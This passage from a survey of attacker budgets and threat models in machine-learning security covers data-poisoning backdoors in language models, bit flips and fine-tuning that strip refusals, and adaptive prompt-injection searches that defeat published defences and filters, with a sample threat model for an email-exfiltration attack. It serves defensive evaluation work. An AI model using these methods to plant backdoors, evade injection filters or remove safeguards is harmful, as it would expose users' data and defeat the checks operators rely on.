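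Smaller increases in cost can still deter some attackers. Suppose a successful jailbreak is worth $10 to an attacker, each attempt costs 10 cents, and the chance of success varies between requests as Beta(0.5, 4.5). After $k$ failures on a request, the next attempt succeeds with probability $0.5/(5+k)$. After 45 failures this probability is 1%, so another attempt is worth no more than it costs and the attacker gives up. By then the attacker has broken about 71% of the requests. If the operator doubles the cost of an attempt to 20 cents, the attacker gives up after 20 failures and breaks 58%. But an attacker who values each success at $100 would still break 87% at the higher price.

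How well cost works as a defence depends heavily on what the attacker stands to gain. It may be enough against spammers, who need to send huge numbers of messages at a profit, but it is much weaker when a single success would be extremely valuable or harmful.

How much a cost deters an attacker also depends on whether they have to pay it every time. A jailbreak that works for many requests, or that someone posts online, can be reused for almost nothing. An attacker whose accounts get banned has to pay for each new one, so bans may deter more than a single long computation would, even if the two cost the same at first.

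The main practical difficulty is that researchers can measure only the resources used by attacks they know. This gives an upper limit on what the least demanding attack needs, and the limit can fall quickly, as it did when label-only attacks went from over 100,000 queries to a few thousand or less. Counting computing operations also leaves out human labour. Nasr and colleagues point out that skilled people still routinely find jailbreaks that automated attacks miss, and a person who thinks of a good prompt in an afternoon uses hardly any computing power.

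Measurements of the resources an attack uses are still useful for comparing two models under the same attacks, or for deciding how many failed attempts an operator should allow before closing an account. But they are weak evidence that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues' rule is safer for judging that, because a defence that survives an attacker with generous resources also survives one with the same access but fewer resources.

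## Limits on poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker who poisons training data usually gets one try, often months before anyone uses the model, and can't watch how the attack is going. The limit on this attacker is how much of the training data they control, which researchers state as either a share of the training set or a number of examples.

For a dataset of fixed size, it makes no difference whether the attack budget is a percentage of the data or a number of poisoned examples. In the SpamBayes experiments, 1% of an inbox of 1,000 messages was ten messages. But developers train larger language models on more text, typically at least 20 tokens per parameter, so a fixed percentage allows more poisoned documents for a larger model. The table assumes 20 tokens per parameter and poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each.

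| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% budget | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Large models are safer if an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, because few people can get 155,000 documents into a training set. But if 250 documents are enough regardless of the training set's size, large models are easier targets, because their training sets have more places to hide those documents.

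### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch in the four sizes in the table. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, and gave some of the smaller models half or twice the usual amount of clean text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50.

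With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them.

The same thing happened with a backdoor that made a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor worked about equally well in runs with the same number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more examples when they were packed densely into the same training steps, perhaps because a model has to learn from them over a certain number of steps. In fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

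These backdoors are simple, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poison. They measured the backdoors planted in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) in models that had not gone through the later training that produces an assistant. More training on clean text weakened the German backdoor.

### Backdoors that need more

Later work on fine-tuning supports counting poisoned examples, but the number needed varies a lot. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found across 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples, not their share, decided whether a backdoor in an agent took hold. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the success rate rose from 1.7% with ten poisoned examples to 100% with 25, though each count was tested in only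 one run.

A backdoor's success also depends on the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor causing misclassification worked well on models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, except Llama 3.1 8B, where it succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time. Yet that model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stops models from refusing requests.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest limit on the 250-document result. The attacker can only add text to the pretraining data and wants the finished agent to run a command of the attacker's choice, so the backdoor has to survive three later stages of clean training. The table shows the success rates for a rare trigger string, counting a request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked.

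| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The last row is an average of three runs, in which the poison made up 0.1% of the text. The other rows are single runs, and larger models had more clean text. It would be rash to infer a general rule from these results, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse with 500,000 documents than with 50,000, and the three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 10.5% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. But 250 documents clearly weren't enough here.

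The attack was far stronger when the trigger was a kind of file path that could turn up in a user's own request. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, it succeeded on 92.7% of requests to the largest model and 50.9% of single attempts. With 250 poisoned documents, it never worked on a model of any size. When the poisoned documents were written in another style, with the same trigger and the same share, the 92.7% fell to 3.2%. The size of a poisoning budget is therefore a poor measure of risk unless the attacker has also found a good way to use it.

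A document is also an imprecise unit. The documents in this experiment averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained roughly as much text as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. Studies that count documents should also report their length.

For some goals the share is the better budget. An attacker may want to make a model worse at everything, with no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, as they raised the poisoned share $\varepsilon$, and found that it roughly follows

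$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. In a simple, smooth model of training, poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean loss is at its minimum to begin with, so it rises with the square of that movement, and doubling the poisoned share should quadruple the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues take as a sign that this simple picture leaves something out. They suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible.

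### What a share costs

A poisoning budget stated as a share of the dataset, such as 0.01% of the training data, does not show what an attacker would need to do to control that share. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated how much money it would cost.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can put new pictures at the old addresses. Researchers checked ten datasets for expired domains that were on sale in August 2022 and ranked the domains by images per dollar. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, the share was between 0.02% and 0.79%, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were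 generally cheaper to poison because more of their domains had expired.

Some known attacks need to poison only 0.01% of the training data, and the price of buying enough domains to do this looks alarmingly low. However, in the work behind the 0.01% figure, the attacker could change captions as well as images. Someone who buys domains can change only the images, so they have to look for domains whose images already have useful captions.

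An attacker can't poison Wikipedia by buying expired domains, and volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so the main constraint is time. Datasets use copies of Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule, so a false edit needs to last only until the next copy is made.

The price of an attack also changes once defenders act. Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted a check that compares each downloaded image with a digital fingerprint of the original. A developer who uses the check will discard swapped images, so an attacker who spends the $60 will not poison that developer's data.

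For ordinary web text, the attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a random page would end up in a training set. They simulated this on stored copies of pages instead of posting anything. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those survived the developer's filters:

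$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages has to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

It wouldn't reproduce the 250-document result, though. Their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish attacks but leaves about two thirds of planted false claims.

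They also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model, but ordinary instruction training reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, whereas in the experiments on agents larger models were more vulnerable. Nobody yet knows whether larger models are generally more vulnerable after later training.

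### When the attacker can't choose the labels

Two attackers who each control 500 training images don't have equal budgets if only one of them can choose the labels. That attacker can put a trigger on pictures of cats and label them as trucks, so that only the trigger explains the label. In a clean-label attack, the labels must be correct, so the trigger has to go on real pictures of trucks. The model can already recognise those by their wheels, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

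This restriction can make attacks much less effective. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two clean-label attacks succeeded only 48.18% and 1.78% of the time when they poisoned 10% of the examples in the target class. The main tests therefore used a higher poisoned share of 50%.

These percentages refer to the target class alone. In a dataset with ten classes of equal size, half of one class is 5% of the whole set, so a clean-label attack reported as "50%" poisons the same number of images as an ordinary attack reported as "5%".

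### A guarantee counted in examples

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence with a proof. A fixed rule called a hash function assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts according to its content. The defender trains a separate classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote. Each example the attacker adds or removes affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

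Suppose an operator splits old emails into 25 parts, and the resulting 25 filters vote 17 to 8 that an advertisement is spam. An attacker who turns four of them changes the vote to 13 to 12, and the operator still blocks the email. A fifth makes it 12 to 13. This decision is therefore safe against any four added emails, whatever they contain. If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the number of additions and removals that the decision can withstand is

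$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

An insider who relabels an old email in effect removes one example and adds another. The hash depends on the label too, so the new version may land in a different part, and two votes may change. The guarantee against four added emails therefore covers only two relabelled ones. For attackers who can only change labels, Levine and Feizi offer a variant in which each classifier also learns from all the training examples without their labels.

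On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the defence guaranteed the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 images added to the training set. On CIFAR-10, it did so against nine. These budgets are about 0.8% of MNIST's 60,000 training images and 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000.

The difference comes from how much data each classifier needs. Withstanding 500 additions requires a lead of about 1,000 votes, so the defender needs at least 1,000 classifiers, each trained on about 60 images. Sixty images may be enough to learn digits passably, but not to recognise photographs. If a classifier needs $n$ examples and there are $N$ in total, the defender can train $N/n$ classifiers and withstand at most about $N/2n$ changes. Doubling the dataset doubles the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, so under this defence the poisoned share of the data matters again.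 *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on what any defence can achieve, and if the conjecture is right, voting of this kind comes within a constant factor of that limit.

The guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger alone doesn't fool classifiers trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by letting each example contribute to several classifiers.

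None of this is much use for pretraining a language model. To withstand 250 added documents, a developer would need to train at least 500 separate models. If the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model in the table were split among them, each would get about half a billion, less than a twentieth of what a 600-million-parameter model normally needs.

### Shares of clients

In federated learning, the usual budget is the share of participating devices, or clients, that the attacker controls. Even a small percentage can mean many devices.

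Suppose a million phones take part and the server picks 100 at random for each round of training. An attacker with 20% of the clients controls 200,000 phones and supplies about 20 of the 100 updates per round. An attacker with 0.1% still needs 1,000 phones, but the chance that a round contains any malicious update is only $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 10%. A defence that fails against the first attacker may be adequate against the second. This difference matters for production systems, which *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) studies.

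A high percentage isn't always absurd. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is already 10% of the clients.

### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

All these limits assume that the model's developer is honest. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers mostly study attacks that poison 5% or less of the dataset because an outside attacker has to avoid alerting the developer. A malicious developer doesn't have this constraint and can poison the entire dataset.

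Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, is in a similar position. They can fine-tune it on any data to remove its refusals, without an operator seeing it. Only the cost of data and computing power limits them, so tests of safeguards cap the number of training steps, examples or tokens used in fine-tuning.

These units aren't interchangeable. A limit of 1,000 steps allows 4 million tokens if each step uses eight examples of 500 tokens, but 256 million if it uses 64 examples of 4,000 tokens. A limit on examples doesn't restrict the number of steps, because an attacker can train on the same examples many times. None of the three limits restricts settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters.

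*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples was enough to jailbreak a model that had been trained to refuse. In 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed the first method to withstand the paper's own rigorous attacks. That claim covers only the attacks and budgets tested, and the title of a 2026 paper, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, is more pessimistic.

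*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the pretraining data, which probably changes which attack budget matters. A few examples may be enough to stop a model from refusing requests for information it has learned. If the model never learned the information, the attacker has to teach it, so the natural measure of the budget is the amount of training text.

### Counting flipped bits

An attacker can also alter weights without any training, by flipping some of the bits that store them in memory. The budget is the number of flips. In an attack called Rowhammer, software repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighboring rows.

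A few bit flips can be enough to ruin a model's accuracy. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an attack in which 13 flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%. In another attack it describes, three flips reduced the accuracy of a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters from 67.3% to zero. That model stores each weight in eight bits, so the attacker changed three bits out of about 64 billion. *SBFA* (2025) claims to break language models with a single bit flip.

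The choice of bit explains how this is possible. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds a number's sign, eight hold its exponent and 23 hold its digits. For a weight of 0.5, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the last digit changes it by less than a ten-millionth. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about $1.7\times10^{38}$, which can swamp everything the model computes afterwards. (*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) illustrates this with a weight of 1.5 and gives the result as about $3.1\times10^{38}$, but under the standard format that flip produces the code for "not a number".)

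These low counts assume an attacker who can pick the most damaging bits, normally by computing gradients from the weights. But Rowhammer can change only some of the bits in real memory. *TFL* (2026), which allows up to 50 flips, found about 5.5 million such bits on its test machine, roughly half of which could change only from 0 to 1 and the rest only from 1 to 0. The attacker therefore has to get the computer to store the target weight where the chosen bit can flip in the needed direction.

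*PrisonBreak* (2024) sets a budget of 25 bit flips for removing a language model's refusals. A search of a real graphics card's memory found only ten bits that would flip. Most of them fell in the mantissa of a weight, where a flip barely changes the value, and only two could reach the highest exponent bit, which the attack relied on. On that card, the location of the flippable bits limited the attack much more than the number of flips allowed.

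## How the chosen threat model changes a study's result

If a developer claims that a language model is safe from bit flips but doesn't say how many flips the attacker can make or which bits the attacker can reach, no experiment can disprove the claim. Even if an attacker ruins the model with three flips, the developer can answer that nobody could have reached those three bits in practice.

Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence because a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Without a threat model, a defence's inventors can dismiss any successful attack as one they never meant to stop. If they claim to stop every attack, anyone can refute them by replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a truck. A claim such as "at most 5% of attacks succeed with 25 flips among the bits that flipped in our memory test" avoids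 both problems.

The limits stated in a threat model also apply to critics of the defence. An attack that exceeds them may show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim that the defence works within those limits.

A falsifiable claim can still be worth very little if the threat model assumes too weak an attacker. Some researchers have tested defences against attackers who don't know that the defence exists, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against such attackers. They later regretted not making that purpose clear, and asked others to stop citing their paper as support for such tests.

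### A defence against copying a model

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Companies that sell access to a language model often want to prevent this, because a customer could use it to build a competing product cheaply. Some defences alter the teacher's outputs so that people can still use them but a student learns less. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) tested one such defence, antidistillation sampling, under several threat models.

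They describe an attacker by two budgets and an interface profile. The query budget $Q$ is the total number of calls to the teacher, and the data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile describes the provider's API, through which customers' programs use the model. It has three parts:

- Input channels include the prompt, the settings for randomness and, with some providers, the option to write the first words of the model's answer (called prefill).
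- Processing covers what the provider does to an output before returning it, such as filtering it or summarising the model's reasoning.
- Output channels include the text and sometimes the probabilities of tokens.

Work that attackers do on their own computers does not count against the attack budget. Earlier evaluations mostly sent each prompt once, so the number of queries $Q$ equalled the number of prompts $D$. But good prompts are hard to write in large numbers, while another query adds only expense and a risk of detection. An attacker who can make more queries than they have prompts can resend a prompt when the answer is wrong.

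Antidistillation sampling changes how the teacher picks each token. If $p(y)$ is the usual probability of token $y$, the teacher samples instead from

$$\tilde p(y) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(y) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(y)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ controls the randomness, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $\hat\Delta(y)$ estimates how much the token would harm a student that learned from it. The provider computes this estimate with a stand-in student model. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and a harmful token has $\lambda\hat\Delta = 1$, while the only alternative has 0. If the teacher normally gives the harmful token a probability of 40%, the defence raises it to 64%, but a probability of 5% rises only to about 13%. The defence therefore interferes most when the teacher's next-token probabilities are close together.

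The experiment used 5,231 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the student had 3 billion. Libon and colleagues concentrated on five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. At the strongest of these, the published defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20% and the student's by about 40%. In the table, "full recovery" means the student does as well as one trained on outputs without the defence.

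| What the attacker does | Queries | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the raw outputs | 5,231 | Up to about 40% less accurate |
| Deletes repeated text first | 5,231 | Better than a student with no distillation, at all five strengths |
| Also retries wrong answers | 10,462 | Almost full recovery at the three weakest strengths |
| Also retries wrong answers | 20,924 | Further gains |
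| Also fixes the first word of each answer | up to 20,924 | About 5 percentage points more, and almost full recovery at all five strengths with the larger budgets |

The defence often made the teacher repeat nonsense until it reached the length limit. A simple program could delete this text, which required no change to the threat model. At the higher strengths, students trained on the raw outputs did worse than students with no distillation, so a defender might have concluded that the outputs were useless to an attacker. In another test, using a commercial language model to mark noisy tokens for deletion weakened the defence even more. With the query budget fixed at 5,231, retrying wrong answers added little, because each retry used a query that could have gone to a new problem.

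The other gains came from changed assumptions. The larger budgets let the attacker replace many of the wrong answers. Fixing the first word made the teacher more certain of what followed, which left the defence fewer chances to change a token. This last attacker is relevant only where the provider supports prefill. DeepSeek's API does, but Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards.

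Libon and colleagues also suggest a non-arbitrary way to choose $Q$. The defence makes the teacher worse for everyone, so honest customers have to retry too. If they need 1.5 queries on average to get a correct answer, the attacker should get at least $1.5D$, or about 7,850 queries. Under this rule, a stronger defence is tested against an attacker with a larger budget. The estimated recovery was again nearly complete at the higher defence strengths, though the researchers interpolated these estimates between the budgets they had tested.

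These results come from one defence, tested with small models on one mathematics dataset. The researchers did not vary the number of prompts, give the attacker token probabilities or put the defence behind an API that summarises reasoning. They also assumed that the attacker could tell which answers were wrong, which is easy for maths problems that come with solutions but much harder for, say, legal advice. None of the three parts of the threat model covers this assumption. At the greatest defence strength they tried, extra queries made almost no difference, but the teacher itself had become a poor product.

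### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, attacking each with a method they thought would suit it. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
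| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% to 94% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

These figures don't rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks and target models. The filter results, for example, are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

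The study defines three levels of access, in which the attacker has the weights and gradients, the model's output scores, or only the text it produces. All the attacks repeatedly propose inputs, score the results, and use the best inputs to propose new ones. For eight of the defences, the researchers used a search attack in which one language model rewrote the injections and another rated the results from 1 to 10. Each search had up to 800 queries, though most stopped improving after 100 to 200. For the other four, they used reinforcement learning, which also updates the attacking model based on what works.

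More than 500 people also attacked the eight defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know which defences were running, if any. At least one person succeeded in every challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search attempted, the people together succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. That comparison favours the people, since there were many of them and the search ran once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

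Some of the rise from almost nothing to over 90% came from better attacks and some from giving the attacker more. The clearest case is MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from an injection, and MELON flags it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the fixed attack from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 23% of the time. The search reached 76% without any information about MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Knowledge of the defence accounts for the last 19 points. The first 53 came from a better attack, but that attack needed queries and feedback, which the fixed attack doesn't use. It still falls under the same threat model unless the defence's inventors had ruled out queries.

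A gradient-based attack succeeded against the RPO defence 96% of the time, and a reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time without using gradients. Breaking this defence therefore didn't require access to the weights.

In other cases the attacker had information that an outsider might not get. The search received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading a suspicious text, and the attacker's score against it depended partly on how likely the model was to produce that key. An outsider could measure this only on their own copy of the detector. The extra information may have raised the success rates, but it wasn't essential against the filters, which people got past many times without seeing the scores.

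The target model also makes a large difference. The next table shows some of the AgentDojo results.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack failed every time on GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so a useless defence would get a perfect score in this test. The search shows that the model was far from safe. It also suggests that Spotlighting, which gave Gemini almost no protection, helped GPT-5 Mini somewhat. "Above 90%" is a fair summary of the results for some target models but not for GPT-5 Mini, though Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would raise its figures too.

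They also left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because an injection can't change such a plan and would fail in most of their scenarios. A related defence, Progent, checks every tool call against fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) found that Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack written against it reached only 2.6%. The study used one small model and one attack template and didn't optimise the attack, so this was a much easier test than the one applied to the twelve defences.

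### A threat model for an email assistant

Narisetty and colleagues say that people who disagree about whether a defence works are often disagreeing about the threat model. Writing the threat model out in full makes such disagreements easier to find. The example below is for an assistant that can search, read and send email for one company employee. A filter inspects incoming mail and raises an alarm if it detects an injection. The test has 100 scenarios, each with an ordinary request from the employee and a confidential email in the mailbox. The budgets are illustrative.

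| Line | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant sends the confidential email to the attacker |
| Attack surface | The subject and text of incoming email |
| Knowledge | A full description of the assistant and the filter, but not their weights |
| Feedback | On a test copy: the assistant's replies, its tool calls and the filter's alarms, but no confidence scores |
| What the attacker can change | One email, written before the employee makes the request |
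| Length budget | 300 words |
| Query budget | 200 runs on the test copy per scenario |
| Delivery budget | One email to the real mailbox |
| Computing budget | One named commercial model to write the emails, and $50 per scenario |
| Success criterion | The confidential text reaches the attacker's address before any alarm |
| Exclusions | A malicious employee, attachments, stolen passwords, poisoned training data and altered weights |

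The operator can now claim that the attacker succeeds in at most 5 of the 100 scenarios, and anyone who stays within the threat model's limits and succeeds in 20 has refuted the claim.

The knowledge, feedback and query lines resemble those of *AttriGuard* (2026), whose attacker gets a description of the defence, a summary of what it blocked and 200 evaluations per case. Feedback should have its own line because small details of an interface can matter a great deal. In the Microsoft guide *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019), Marshall, Parikh and colleagues tell reviewers to ask who can call a model and whether it returns raw confidence scores.

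The success criterion includes the alarm because an operator warned in time can stop the assistant. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses the same rule. The tester should also record whether the assistant finished the employee's job. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) penalises a defence when the assistant detects the injection but abandons the job.

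### Changing one line at a time

If a change to the threat model only adds to the attacker's options, the old success rate becomes a minimum for the new one, and the tester has to look for new attacks. If the change only removes options, the tester has to check whether the successful attacks relied on any of them.

| Changed line | New assumption | What the tester has to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant deletes the email | The whole search, since the old attacks asked for something else |
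| Attack surface | Attachments count too | The search, with instructions in attachments |
| Knowledge | The attacker doesn't know about the filter | The search, without the description |
| Feedback | The attacker sees the filter's confidence score | The search, with the score |
| What can be changed | Two emails | The search, with instructions split between them |
| Length budget | 50 words | The search, wherever the successful email was longer |
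| Query budget | 50 runs | Only the delivery, using the best email from the first 50 runs |
| Query budget | 800 runs | The unsuccessful searches, continued from run 200 |
| Delivery budget | Ten copies of the email | Only the delivery |
| Computing budget | A stronger model writes the emails | The whole search |
| Success criterion | Alarms don't matter | First a recount from the logs, then the search |
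| Exclusions | The employee is the attacker | A new test for jailbreaks |

The query and delivery budgets are easy to confuse. The attacker uses queries to find an email that works on a test copy, and deliveries to send it to the real mailbox. A language model's output is partly random, so an email that worked in testing may fail when delivered. If it works 30% of the time, ten independent deliveries of the same email raise the chance of at least one success to about 97%, without the attacker learning anything new.

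If alarms no longer matter, a recount from the logs gives only a minimum for the attacker's success. The logs record which emails got the confidential text out despite an alarm, but the search that produced those emails was designed to avoid alarms. An attacker who could ignore alarms might have written blunter and more effective emails.

How strictly a test defines attack success can affect the result as much as any attack budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with all the right numbers and almost exactly the right text. This test would probably count an agent as safe if it sent the confidential email to a misspelled address. Requiring only a call to the right tool would give an equal or higher attack success rate on the same runs.

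They also changed the usual goal. Their attacker wants the agent to make an unrelated and often harmless tool call, such as recording someone's vital signs while the user is booking a tutor. A harmless goal tests whether the model follows the attacker's instructions, while the goal in the example tests whether the employee loses a secret. The same model could do badly on the first test and well on the second, because it may recognise that leaking a secret is harmful and refuse, yet follow other instructions hidden in an email.

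In the same study, a group of AI agents that shared notes searched for the injections. All the target models were much less resistant to more capable attackers. The threat model should therefore include the name of the model that writes the emails, and the result may go out of date when a more capable one appears.

Excluding a malicious employee also hides the borderline case in which an honest employee copies text from a stranger's website into the request. The attacker's words then arrive through a channel that the threat model treats as trusted, and none of the tests above would cover them.

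### Results over a range of budgets

A tester who runs 200 queries per scenario can report more than the success rate at 200. For each scenario $i$, the tester notes the run $t_i$ at which the search first found an email that worked. With $n$ scenarios, the success rate at any smaller budget $q$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(q) = \frac{\text{number of scenarios with } t_i \le q}{n}$$

Suppose that searches in six of ten scenarios first succeeded at runs 3, 8, 15, 40, 90 and 160, and that searches in the other four found nothing.

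| Query budget | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

This gives the same kind of curve as a plot of accuracy against ε, and reading the curve in the other direction gives Budget@τ. The four failures should be reported as "more than 200" because further runs might have succeeded.

Leaving out failed searches makes an attack appear to need fewer queries than it does. In this example, the median number of queries is 27.5 for the six successful searches but 125 for all ten. Nasr and colleagues report medians for successful searches only. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, that median is 73.5 queries, but the search succeeded in only 47% of the scenarios, so the median over all scenarios must be above 800.

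A success rate reported for a single number of attempts can make the same model look secure or vulnerable, depending on the number chosen. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where the same attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Knowledge and interface features aren't numbers, so they can't go on the horizontal axis. The tester can draw one curve for each level of access, such as one for attackers who know about the filter and one for those who don't. Different kinds of budget also need separate axes or curves. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues point out that a poisoned share of the data, a limit on pixel changes and a query budget restrict different resources, so they aren't equivalent measures of an attacker's strength.

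To compare defences, *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies the same fixed attacks to each one, because a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack. But a fixed attack may suit one defence and not another, and it can miss weaknesses entirely, as it did with GPT-5 Mini. A fairer method is to run a new search against each defence with the same attacker access and budgets, even though the resulting emails will differ. The tester should also run the search with no defence, as *AttackEval* (2026) does for its own email assistant, to find out how much of the protection comes from the model.

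If a tester combines several attacks, as AutoAttack does for images, they must add the attacks' budgets. Two searches of 200 queries each should be plotted at 400 queries on the curve, and testing a defence against only one of them is an easier test.

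## How closely assumed attackers match real ones

A threat model can be complete and still describe an attacker who doesn't exist. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that this was true of most research on defences against adversarial examples. They found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random test input, may change it by at most ε under some norm, and succeeds if the model makes a mistake. Many of the papers called such changes a security threat, but few described a system whose attackers would have to follow these rules.

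### The dispute over small perturbations

Rules that limit attackers to small changes fit a real attacker only if the attacker has to keep the change too small to notice and can't start from a different input. Gilmer and colleagues found no real system where both were true. They accept that a subtle change can help an attacker, because people may take longer to discover the attack and find it harder to prove. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change work will use an obvious one.

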